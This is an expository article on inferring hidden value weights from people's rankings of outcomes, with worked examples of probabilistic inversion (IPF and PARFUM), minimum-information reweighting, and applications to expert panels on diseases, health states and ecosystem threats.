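# Recovering hidden value weights from judgments about outcomes: probabilistic inversion, preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning

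## Hidden weights and the judgments that reveal them

When someone compares options that differ in several ways, the result depends on how much each difference counts. Decision analysts describe this with value weights, the numbers that multiply an option's scores on health, money, risk or any other measurable feature in a person's utility function. Nobody can observe these weights directly, but people can usually rank a handful of concrete options, and several fields have developed methods for inferring the weights from such rankings. The main families are probabilistic inversion, from risk analysis; preference learning, from psychology, econometrics and machine learning; and inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour over a sequence of decisions.

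### Outcomes, attributes and the linear model

An outcome is a concrete option or scenario that people judge, and an attribute is a measurable feature of it. In *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010) described hypothetical animal-borne diseases by nine attributes, including the chance that the disease reaches the Netherlands (in per cent), the speed of its spread (in days) and the economic damage (in millions of euros). To make these quantities comparable, they converted every attribute to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most threatening level. For four attributes they took logarithms first, so that a rise in damage from 5 to 50 million euros counts as much as a rise from 500 million to 5 billion.

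The simplest way to combine the scores is the linear value model:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the outcome's score on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight the person gives that attribute, and so on. The scores are the same for everybody, but each person has their own weights.

Suppose a town must choose one of three programmes. Experts have scored each from 0 to 1 on health (the first attribute) and on money saved (the second), where higher is better. Each resident's utility for a programme is w times its health score plus (1 − w) times its savings score, where w lies between 0 and 1.

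| Programme | Health | Savings | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

Someone who cares only about health has w = 1, and someone who cares only about money has w = 0. B has the same utility for everyone because its two scores are equal.

Adding up scores in this way assumes that the attributes do not interact. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, give two conditions. Preferences over any group of attributes must not depend on the levels of the other attributes, and the strength of someone's preference between two levels of a single attribute must not depend on them either. The linear model also requires that equal steps in a score always count equally.

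Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, describes a sensible pattern of preference that a linear model cannot represent. A person wants to close a dirty factory when unemployment is low and pollution is high, but to keep it open when unemployment is high and pollution is low. If closure removes the same amount of pollution and the same number of jobs in both situations, it changes a linear utility by the same amount, so a person with fixed weights would have to favour closure both times or neither time. Cooke considers the pattern inconsistent with the axioms of multi-attribute utility theory in general. That seems too strong, because a sum of two curved scores can accommodate the pattern if each further unit of pollution or unemployment hurts more than the last. Still, the linear form is an assumption that analysts have to check against data.

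### The free choice of zero and unit

Preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75, and if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second scale is u′ = 4u + 1, and it represents the same preferences, as does any other scale made by multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant.

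For a resident with w = 0.7, programmes A, B and C have utilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 on the first scale, and 3.8, 3.4 and 2.2 on the second. The order is the same on both scales, and the gap between A and B is still a third of the gap between B and C.

The linear model has no constant term because adding one would not change any comparison. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison either, so analysts usually scale the weights to add up to 1. Since only the ratios between weights matter, n attributes leave n − 1 numbers to find. With two attributes, the single number w is enough.

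The same freedom applies to each person separately, so comparing utilities between people requires care. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two travellers may rank all options and lotteries the same way even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. In *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, Neslo and Cooke (2011) explicitly assume that everyone in the group agrees that some good consequence is better than some bad one, and they use these two consequences to set the unit and the zero for all. In the town, weights that add up to 1 set the same scale for every resident, because a programme that scores 0 on both attributes then has utility 0 and one that scores 1 on both has utility 1, but no ranking could show that the difference between those two programmes matters equally to two residents.

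### Why analysts ask about outcomes

An analyst can ask people for their weights or infer the weights from people's judgments of whole alternatives, such as pairwise comparisons. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) calls the stated weights direct preference information and the judgments indirect. There are good reasons to use indirect information.

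A weight means nothing without the units of its attribute. Suppose a savings score of 1 stands for 10 million euros. If the analyst starts to record savings in millions, every savings score becomes ten times larger, so the weight must become ten times smaller to represent the same preferences. A question like "how important is money to you?" doesn't specify any units.

The range of the scale matters for the same reason. Suppose a resident has w = 0.5 and so ranks B first, with a utility of 0.6 against 0.5 for both A and C. The analyst then stretches the savings scale so that a score of 1 stands for 20 million euros. The programmes have not changed, but B now scores (0.6, 0.3) and C scores (0, 0.5). To express the same preferences, the resident must double the weight on savings relative to health, giving weights of 1/3 on health and 2/3 on savings. If the resident still answers "half and half",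 the utilities become 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C, and the analyst wrongly concludes that A is the favourite.

People do make this mistake. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking for weights. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Weights from the other two methods, which ask about changes or trade-offs between specific levels, did change, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports that weights changed too little under both methods it tested.

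Neslo and Cooke add the objection that a patient who chooses a treatment is choosing a state of health, never "mobility" by itself. The value of mobility also depends on what the other attributes cover, so a respondent has to know what falls under "self-care" and "usual activities" to avoid counting the same limitation twice.

Stated weights are also hard to test. Cooke points out that if John says he prefers closing the factory, one can see whether he votes for closure. But if he says that closing it is nine times as good as leaving it open, no behaviour corresponds to the nine. With rankings of outcomes, the analyst can fit the weights to some of the rankings and check whether they predict the rest.

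Other evidence suggests that people can report their own weights fairly accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films with nine attributes each, then asked how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and weights fitted to the same person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

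So people can know their own priorities. The argument about testing is stronger, because Morris and colleagues needed the 100 choices to find out that the reports were accurate, and participants had just made those choices when they reported. In the same experiments, only 40% of participants chose in the way the linear model describes, and the others used shortcuts to simplify the task.

Questions about outcomes can also produce biased answers. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to compare imaginary apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops, and to adjust one attribute until two apartments were equally attractive. The choice of reference attribute should not affect the resulting weights, but it did. The most important attribute received an average weight of 0.592 when it was the reference and 0.553 when the least important attribute was. The middle attribute's average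 weight went from 0.272 to 0.331, and for one participant it moved by about 0.66. Sun and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value. People can rank options without finding an exact point of indifference, so rankings plausibly avoid this problem, though the experiment did not test them.

Asking about outcomes is also difficult because there are so many of them. Neslo and Cooke worked with states of health described by six attributes at three levels each, which gives 729 states and 265,356 pairs. A person can rank perhaps seven items at a time. The linear model makes the task manageable because people need to rank only a few small groups of states, and the six weights inferred from their rankings then give a utility for all 729.

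### From weights to rankings, and back

Going forward, from weights to rankings, is simple arithmetic. In the town, A beats B if w is above 0.6, C beats B if w is below 0.4, and A beats C if w is above 0.5. As w rises from 0 to 1, a resident's full ranking therefore runs through four orders:

- C, B, A when w is below 0.4
- B, C, A when w is between 0.4 and 0.5
- B, A, C when w is between 0.5 and 0.6
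- A, B, C when w is above 0.6

Three programmes can be ranked in six orders, but no value of w produces the two that put B last. If many residents ranked B last, the model or the scores would have to be wrong.

The inverse problem is to find the weights from the ranking. If a person prefers outcome a to outcome b, their weights must make w₁(a₁ − b₁) + ... + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ) positive. Each comparison gives an inequality of this kind, which rules out some of the possible weights. All the comparisons together usually leave a region of possible weights rather than a single point. For example, a resident who ranks the programmes B, A, C has a w between 0.5 and 0.6.

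Analysts can also work back from choices to weights without consulting anybody. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed exploring the space of weights to find those that would make each alternative the preferred one. A common summary is the central weight vector, the average of all the sampled weights that put a given alternative first (*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, 2026). If the analyst samples w evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. Weights around 0.8 would justify choosing A whether or not any resident holds them, so analysts still need residents' answers to find out what weights they hold.

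### Variation between people and uncertainty about one person

When many people answer, the natural result is a distribution over weights, which can mean two different things. If 60% of its mass lies above w = 0.6, this may mean that 60 in every 100 residents have a w above 0.6, or that an analyst studying a single resident is 60% confident that this resident's w is above 0.6.

Risk analysts call differences between people "variability" and lack of knowledge "uncertainty". According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025), more or better data can reduce or eliminate uncertainty, but can only help describe variability better. Asking the single resident more questions would reduce the analyst's uncertainty, but interviewing more people across the town would not reduce the differences between residents.

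Here, "weight distribution" always means how weights vary across a population. Train (2012), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like a campground at the site because they can stay overnight, and others dislike the crowds and noise. The average weight on campgrounds could be near zero and describe hardly any of the anglers. Neslo and Cooke go further and call the search for "the" utility function of a group a fool's errand.

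The two meanings are connected in practice. If 60 people in a random sample of 100 have a w above 0.6, the share in the whole town is uncertain, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Knowing how w varies across people can also reduce uncertainty about a new person. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska (2013) used a database from prenatal diagnosis to estimate how utilities vary across a population made up of several subgroups. She could then estimate a person's utilities well from far fewer questions.

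### Three ways to work backwards

In probabilistic inversion, the analyst looks for a distribution over hidden parameters, here the weights, that reproduces the observed distribution of answers when passed through the model. In practice, an algorithm draws many candidate weights from a starting distribution and adjusts how much each candidate counts until the simulated answers match the real ones.

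Preference learning fits utilities or weights to choices or rankings, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed answers most probable. It normally treats choice as partly random, most often with the logit model, in which people tend to choose the option with the higher utility.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, from a sequence of someone's decisions. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its weights serve as value weights, but they are inferred from actions instead of a ranking of finished outcomes.

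All three can start from the same modest data. Suppose 100 residents of the town each name their first choice among the three programmes:

| First choice | Weights that lead to it | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | w above 0.6 | 60 |
| B | w between 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 |
| C | w below 0.4 | 30 |

The fractions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 are the response shares, the proportions of the panel that give each possible answer. The analyst has only these shares from which to infer the 100 residents' weights.

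## How probabilistic inversion works

### From measurable quantities to hidden coefficients

Probabilistic inversion began in risk analysis, where analysts often need a probability distribution for model coefficients that nobody can measure. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, takes an example from a joint European and American project on the consequences of nuclear accidents. A plume of radioactive material spreads sideways as the wind carries it away from the plant. A simple model of this is

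spread = A·zᴮ

where z is the distance downwind in metres, and A and B are coefficients that depend on the stability of the atmosphere.

To find out how uncertain the model's predictions are, an analyst needs a joint distribution for A and B. It makes little sense to ask experts for one. The unit of A is metres to the power 1 − B, so it changes whenever B does, and neither coefficient has an obvious physical meaning. But researchers can measure the spread itself by releasing a tracer. The project therefore asked experts for quantiles of the spread at five distances. (A 5% quantile is a value that the expert gives the spread a 5% chance of falling below.) Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights gave these targets, in metres:

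| Distance | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 33 | 95 | 195 |
| 1 km | 65 | 172 | 346 |
| 3 km | 175 | 446 | 1,040 |
| 10 km | 448 | 1,220 | 3,370 |
| 30 km | 1,100 | 2,820 | 8,250 |

The analyst must find a distribution for A and B under which the formula reproduces all fifteen numbers. The experts could use whatever plume model they preferred, even if they did not believe in the formula, because no question mentioned A or B.

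*Probabilistic inversion of expert judgments in the quantification of model uncertainty* (Kraan and Bedford, 2005) states that experts can generally assess observable quantities but not abstract parameters, and gives further examples from environmental modelling and banking. Value weights, like A and B, are abstract parameters, because they are coefficients in the analyst's model of how people rank outcomes.

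### No solution, or many

Ordinary inversion means finding an x such that G(x) = y for an observed number y. In probabilistic inversion, x and y are replaced by random quantities X and Y. Neslo and Cooke call a random vector X a probabilistic inverse of G at Y if G(X) has the same distribution as Y. In the plume problem, X is the pair (A, B), G is the formula evaluated at five distances, and Y is the spread at those distances. In the town, X is the w of a randomly chosen resident, G is the rule that turns w into a first choice, and Y is a first choice of A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The calculation is the same in both cases, although the plume distribution describes uncertainty and the town distribution describes variation between people.

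An inversion problem is feasible if at least one distribution solves it exactly. Kraan gives an example of an infeasible problem, in which G turns a number x into the pair (x, ½) and the target is a distribution spread evenly over a square. Every output of G lies on a single line through the square, so no distribution for x can produce the target. In the town, the problem is also infeasible if some residents rank B last, because no w leads to that ranking.

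Feasible problems usually have many solutions. If G takes the difference of two numbers and the target is always zero, any distribution over pairs of equal numbers is a solution. In the town, the 60 residents who chose A might all have w = 0.7, or all have w = 1, or be spread between 0.6 and 1 in any way.

### The solution that departs least from the start

To choose among the solutions, the analyst specifies a starting distribution for the hidden parameters and looks for the solution that departs from it least. The usual measure of departure is relative information, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the starting distribution gives probability pᵢ to the i-th possible value of the parameters and another distribution gives it qᵢ, the relative information of q with respect to p is

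I(q|p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For a single question, the best solution has a simple form. Group the parameter values by the answer they lead to. Let P(k) be the share of answer k that the starting distribution predicts, and T(k) the target share. Every exact solution gives group k a total probability of T(k), so the solutions differ only in how they divide that total within the group. The relative information splits in the same way:

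I(q|p) = Σ T(k) ln(T(k)/P(k)) + Σ T(k) I(qₖ|pₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the starting distribution and the solution within group k, each rescaled to add up to 1. The first sum is the same for every solution. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if each group keeps its original internal proportions. So the minimum-information solution rescales each group as a whole:

new density = starting density × target share / predicted share

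Kraan proves that this solution is unique, including for continuous quantities. Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026) show in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints* that the same formula also minimises the other f-divergences, a large family of measures of departure that includes relative information. So the choice of measure within this family doesn't change the solution when there is only one question. The formula requires the starting distribution to give some probability to every answer that people gave, since otherwise it divides by zero.

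Suppose the analyst in the town example starts with w spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 across that range, so the predicted share of each answer is the length of its interval.

| First choice | Weights | Predicted share | Target share | New density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | below 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A | above 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

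One pass solves the problem. The average weight within each interval is the interval's midpoint, so the mean weight rises from 0.5 to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.59.

The relative information of this solution is about 0.09. If everyone who chose A instead had a weight between 0.9 and 1, the distribution would reproduce the first choices just as well, so those choices are no evidence against it. Its mean weight would be 0.68 and its relative information 0.92. The extra 0.83 is the second sum in the formula above, which is the 60% of residents who chose A times the logarithm of 4, because their weights now occupy a quarter of the interval from 0.6 to 1. The solution's density is flat over that interval only because the starting density was flat, and a different starting density would give a different mean.

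This resembles Bayesian inference, and Kraan compares the starting distribution to a Bayesian prior. But Jiang and colleagues describe a standard Bayesian analysis as estimating how plausible each fixed value of the parameter is, given noisy data. If the analyst assumed that the whole town shared one w and that residents chose with some random error, 10,000 residents' answers would narrow the distribution almost to a point. In probabilistic inversion, 10,000 residents would produce a distribution exactly as wide as 100 residents with the same response shares, because the width represents real differences between people.

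### Several questions at once

Reweighting the distribution once is enough when people answer one question, but when they answer several, reweighting it to match the second usually spoils the match with the first. The two main algorithms for this problem both reweight a fixed sample of candidates. Neslo and Cooke demonstrate them with ten candidates, far fewer than a real application would need.

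In Neslo and Cooke's example, a population chooses a favourite from options 1, 2 and 3, and then a favourite from options 2, 3 and 4. The target shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first choice and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for the second. For simplicity, the hidden parameters are the four options' utilities rather than weights on attributes. Neslo and Cooke draw ten sets of utilities at random between 0 and 1, treat each set as a virtual stakeholder, and work out what it would choose. The first virtual stakeholder has utilities of 0.60, 0.14, 0.82 and 0.40, so it picks option 3 both times.

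At the start, each of the ten virtual stakeholders has a probability of 0.1. Two choose option 1 from the first set, three choose option 2 and five choose option 3, so the predicted shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) takes the questions in turn and applies the one-question formula to each. To match the first set, it multiplies the probability of everyone who chose option 1 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, leaves the probabilities of those who chose option 2 unchanged, and multiplies the rest by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each virtual stakeholder now has a probability of 0.25, 0.1 or 0.04. Under these probabilities, the shares in the second set are 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so IPF multiplies by 0.25/0.45, 0.5/0.41 and 0.25/0.14. The second set now matches exactly, but the shares in the first have moved to 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, so IPF repeats the cycle. After 5 cycles every share is within about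 0.0001 of its target, and after 17 every share matches its target to seven decimal places.

The other algorithm, PARFUM ("parameter fitting for uncertain models"), starts from the same probabilities for every question, calculates the adjustment each question would require on its own, and averages the adjustments. The ninth virtual stakeholder chose option 1 and then option 3. The first question would raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.25 and the second would leave it at 0.1, so PARFUM sets it to 0.175. Averaging slows progress, so PARFUM needs 75 iterations to reach the same precision.

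The ten virtual stakeholders give six different pairs of answers. Their total probabilities develop as follows:

| Choices | Virtual stakeholders | Start | IPF, one cycle | IPF, final | PARFUM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 0.4 | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 3, then 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2, then 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 2, then 2 | 5, 10 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
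| 1, then 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 1, then 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.355 | 0.355 |

The two final columns differ only in the fourth decimal place, but both algorithms have selected from a range of solutions. The total in the first row could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and once it is fixed, the target shares determine all the other rows. For example, a total of 0.1 would require 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.4 in the rows below. IPF ends at 0.145 because that solution has the least relative information with respect to the ten equal probabilities.

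Both algorithms only compute what each candidate would choose and never work backwards from choices to weights, so the utility function can include squared terms or interactions between attributes without any change to the procedure. The algorithms also don't assume anything about how weights are related across the population. If people who value health highly also tend to value safety, the reweighting can produce that correlation even when the starting distribution treats the two weights as independent.

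### What mathematicians have proved

In 1975 Imre Csiszár proved the central result about IPF. He used the term "I-projection" for the distribution that satisfies a constraint while departing as little as possible from a given distribution. Each step of IPF is an I-projection onto the answers to one question. According to *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion* (Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, 2006), Csiszár showed that if IPF converges, its limit is the I-projection of the starting distribution onto all the constraints together. He also showed that, for a finite set of candidates, IPF converges whenever an exact solution exists that uses only candidates with a positive starting probability.

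An identity for relative information helps to explain why. If s is any exact solution, then a single step of IPF from p to p′ satisfies

I(s|p) = I(s|p′) + I(p′|p)

Every step therefore brings the distribution closer to every exact solution by an amount equal to the size of the step. The initial distance is finite, so the steps must eventually become very small.

With continuous distributions, small steps don't guarantee convergence. Relative information behaves roughly like a squared distance, so steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on have a finite total, but the corresponding distances, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, add up to infinity, and the distribution could in principle keep drifting forever. In *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, Shi and Estep (2026) prove convergence under extra conditions that limit how large the reweighting factors can become. Jiang and colleagues published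 a proof earlier that year, but in November they reported a gap in it and added a further condition to close it. Analysts who work with a finite sample and a finite list of answers can rely on Csiszár's theorem without checking any of these conditions.

Whether PARFUM converges is less settled. Du and colleagues prove that its steps shrink to zero and that, if the problem is feasible, any distribution PARFUM leaves unchanged is an exact solution, but they do not prove convergence. Neslo and Cooke write that it always converges, but the proof they cite, by František Matúš, was unpublished. Shi and Estep still describe the convergence of a similar averaging method as unknown, despite some empirical evidence that it converges.

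### When no distribution fits

These guarantees for IPF apply only to feasible problems. In the published version of *Techniques for generic probabilistic inversion*, Du and colleagues concede that real problems are "typically infeasible".

The problem can be infeasible for several reasons. Experts who don't accept the analyst's model may give quantiles that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. People also contradict themselves. In Neslo and Cooke's study of health states, 6 of the 19 participants did not rank the states consistently across overlapping groups. The linear model also rules out some answers, so the problem becomes infeasible if even a few people give them. Each additional question adds more shares to match, while the number of weights stays the same.

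A second question to the residents shows how the two algorithms handle inconsistent answers. Suppose the analyst asks the same 100 residents to choose between A and C alone, and 75 choose A. Thirty residents had named C as their favourite of all three, so at most 70 should now choose A. At least five people have contradicted themselves, and no distribution of w can match both sets of answers.

Starting from a uniform distribution, IPF ends up in a cycle. After each fit to the first question, the shares of first choices are exactly 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but only 70% of residents prefer A to C. After each fit to the second question, 75% prefer A to C, but the shares of first choices are 0.64, 0.11 and 0.25. The result depends on when the analyst stops, because IPF matches only the most recently fitted question exactly.

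PARFUM settles between the two. It predicts first-choice shares of 0.62, 0.10 and 0.28 for A, B and C, with 72.5% of residents preferring A to C. Both algorithms also remove all residents with w between 0.4 and 0.5. These residents would choose B first and prefer C to A, and the data already contain too few people who prefer C to A.

Vomlel, in *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model*, also finds that IPF tends to fall into cycles when its inputs are inconsistent. The results can be worse in larger problems, where Du and colleagues warn that IPF may concentrate nearly all the probability on a few candidates and match some variables well while getting others "wildly wrong". They recommend IPF for feasible problems, because of its minimum-information property, and PARFUM for infeasible ones.

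PARFUM is a reasonable choice here because of what it minimises. At each iteration, it reduces the total relative information between the target shares and the predicted shares, summed over the questions. The final value of this sum measures how infeasible the problem is, and is zero if an exact solution exists. The target shares are fixed, so minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising

Σ target share × ln(predicted share)

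over all the answers to all the questions. This is the log-likelihood of the answers per respondent, if every question has the same number of respondents and each question's answers count as a separate set of data. When no exact solution exists, PARFUM is therefore doing a kind of maximum-likelihood estimation, although it estimates a whole distribution of weights and assumes that each candidate chooses without error.

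To find out whether a poor fit is due to the linear form, Neslo and Cooke also fit a model in which each option has its own free utility. If this model can reproduce the answers and the linear model cannot, the problem lies in the linear form. If neither can, either the respondents were inconsistent or the sample of candidates was too small.

### The limits of a finite sample

A problem that is feasible in theory can be infeasible for a particular sample, because reweighting can't create candidates that the sample does not contain. In the example with ten virtual stakeholders, only the second and the fourth chose option 4. Without them, no reweighting could have given option 4 its share of 0.25, even though many possible utilities lead to that choice.

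Jiang and colleagues check for missing answers by averaging the ratio of target to predicted density over the starting sample. The average should be close to 1, and they usually allow a deviation of 0.1. If the analyst in the town had considered only values of w between 0.5 and 1, the starting distribution would predict shares of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The average ratio would then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is below 1 by 0.3, the share of residents who chose C.

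Even when every answer is represented, a few candidates can hold most of the probability. In Neslo and Cooke's final solution, two of the ten virtual stakeholders together have 55% of it. The effective sample size, commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, is about 5, so an average over the ten is about as precise as an average over five equally weighted draws.

Kraan's plume calculations show how much the choice of candidates can matter. His algorithm, PREJUDICE, takes combinations of the experts' quantiles, finds values of A and B that come close to reproducing each combination, and draws candidates around those values. It then finds the minimum-information solution for these candidates. Kraan ran it five times on the same expert data, each time with a different random selection of 50 combinations and 900 candidates in total. The median of B was fairly stable,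 between 0.91 and 0.97, but the median of A ranged from 0.165 to 0.246 and its 5% quantile from 0.001 to 0.020. Kraan concluded that the candidates didn't cover everything they should, and developed a version that keeps adding new ones where they would most improve the fit.

He also compared PREJUDICE with an early version of PARFUM that took the average only once. Both roughly reproduced the experts' quantiles, though PREJUDICE came closer. But the rank correlation between A and B was −0.90 with PREJUDICE and −0.06 with PARFUM. An analyst who checked only the predicted spreads could easily miss such a difference. The two algorithms again used different candidates.

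Solving the model backwards to choose candidate parameter values takes a lot of computation, and for some models it is too difficult. Du and colleagues prefer to draw one very large sample at the start. Their algorithms process the candidates one at a time, so the whole sample never has to fit in memory. *Sequential Data-Consistent Model Inversion* presents a compromise, an algorithm that repeatedly draws new parameter values as the fit improves.

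A large sample can only partly make up for a badly placed start. Shi and Estep simulated a population with two clusters of parameter values and began their search about seven standard deviations from the larger cluster. IPF moved most of the probability to the right place within a few cycles, but it took 425 cycles to converge, and the result was less accurate than with a better start.

This is less of a problem for value weights than for physical coefficients, because weights that are positive and add up to 1 occupy a bounded region, and the analyst can sample all of it. The town has only one weight, so a thousand evenly spaced values of w would be ample. But with nine attributes the region has eight dimensions, and the weights that produce a particular ranking may fill only a tiny part of it.

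### Fitting priors to predicted data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use an expert's knowledge in a Bayesian analysis. They need a prior, a distribution for the parameters before they see the data, but experts find it easier to predict data than to describe parameters. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, reviews recent methods that start from such predictions. Bockting and colleagues adjust a prior step by step until the model's predictions match the expert's quantiles, averages or histograms, and Manderson and Goudie do something similar with a different search algorithm. In Pitcan's own method, the expert gives example values and rates how plausible each one is. Pitcan finds that these ratings can improve the prior even with relative errors of up to about 60%. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) treats the expert's predictions as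 the results of an imaginary earlier experiment. An expert who expects half of all patients to respond to a certain dose might contribute the equivalent of ten patients at that dose, five of whom responded. These methods resemble the plume problem more than the town's, because the distribution they produce describes uncertainty.

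## What probabilistic inversion found in panels of experts and stakeholders

A small group of researchers, many of them working with Cooke at Delft University of Technology, has used probabilistic inversion to estimate the weights behind a panel's rankings. Kurowicka and colleagues applied it to ranking animal-borne diseases for a Dutch monitoring project, and Neslo and Cooke applied it to valuing states of health. Neslo's doctoral dissertation (2011), *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, reanalyses the health data and adds a study of threats to coastal ecosystems. Teck, Halpern and colleagues (2010) report a larger study of the same threats in *Using expert judgment to estimate marine ecosystem vulnerability in the California Current*. Flari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2011) asked experts to judge foods containing engineered nanoparticles in *Expert judgment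 based multi-criteria decision model to address uncertainties in risk assessment*. Neslo, Tarantola and Cooke, in *Stakeholder Preference with Probabilistic Inversion*, asked staff of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre which of two countries they would rather invest in.

| Outcomes | People | Attributes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hypothetical diseases | 11 experts | 9 | Rank six overlapping groups of seven |
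| 17 states of health | 19, of whom 17 were not health professionals | 6 | Rank five overlapping groups of five |
| 30 threats to ecosystems | 64 experts, then 102 | 5 | Rank the five worst (the 64 also ranked the five mildest) |
| 26 hypothetical foods | 21 experts | 10 | Rank the five safest and the five least safe |
| 8 countries | 27 experts | 9 | Choose from each of 28 pairs |

The two ecosystem studies are not independent. They used the same 30 scenarios, and NCEAS, the Californian research centre that ran the surveys, lists both as products of one working group.

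### Checking the answers before fitting

In the disease study, each expert received the diseases as cards and laid out each group in order of severity. The last two diseases in a group usually reappeared as the first two in the next. With this design, people don't have to order 30 cards at once, and researchers can check whether they order the same pair the same way twice. Only one of the 11 experts was always consistent. Another changed the order of repeated diseases in every group, and the rest made one or two reversals.

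In the health study, 13 of the 19 people were fully consistent. Four pairs of states appeared twice, so Neslo calculates that someone answering at random would have a 1/16 chance of passing. Among 19 such people, about one would pass. Neslo and Cooke based most of their analysis on the 13 consistent people, which improves the fit but also changes whose preferences the weights describe.

The ecosystem studies used a different check. If one threat scores at least as high as another on all five attributes, no set of positive weights can make the second threat the worse of the two. This rules out 23 of the 30 threats as a consistent first choice. In the study by Teck and colleagues, 15 of the 102 experts put one of the 23 first; random choice would have produced about 78. In the smaller study, 22.4% of first choices were among the 23. Neslo points out that such an expert need not be confused.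 The scenarios had labels such as "invasive species", and the expert may have known something about invasive species that the five scores left out.

Kurowicka and colleagues and Neslo and Cooke also tested whether panel members agreed with one another more than chance would explain. If m people rank n outcomes, add up the ranks that each outcome receives, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Kendall's coefficient of concordance is then

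W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W equals 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. In the health study, W was between 0.32 and 0.51. For the first five groups of diseases, S was between 680 and 1,866, which gives a W of 0.20 to 0.55. For the sixth group, the mildest diseases, S was only 340 and W was 0.10. An S of 630 would have been enough to reject random ordering at the 5% level. Kurowicka and colleagues inferred that experts find it hard to tell mild diseases apart, and they dropped the sixth group.

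This inference is shaky because W measures agreement between people, not how carefully each person answered. Suppose half the town's residents rank the programmes A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. All three programmes receive the same total and W is 0, even though every resident has clear preferences. Probabilistic inversion is meant to describe such differences, so a low W alone is a poor reason to discard data. Repeated pairs are better evidence of carelessness because they show whether each person answers consistently.

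### How closely the linear model fits

To measure fit, Neslo and Cooke compared the share of people who gave each state each rank with the share in the fitted population. R-squared, the fraction of the variation in the observed shares that the fitted shares account for, was 0.896 for all 19 people and 0.964 for the 13 consistent ones. (The dissertation gives 0.906 for all 19.)

They then fitted the model without attributes, in which each state has its own free utility, and R-squared rose to 0.999. This fit is a useful benchmark for the linear model because free utilities don't restrict how anyone ranks the states.

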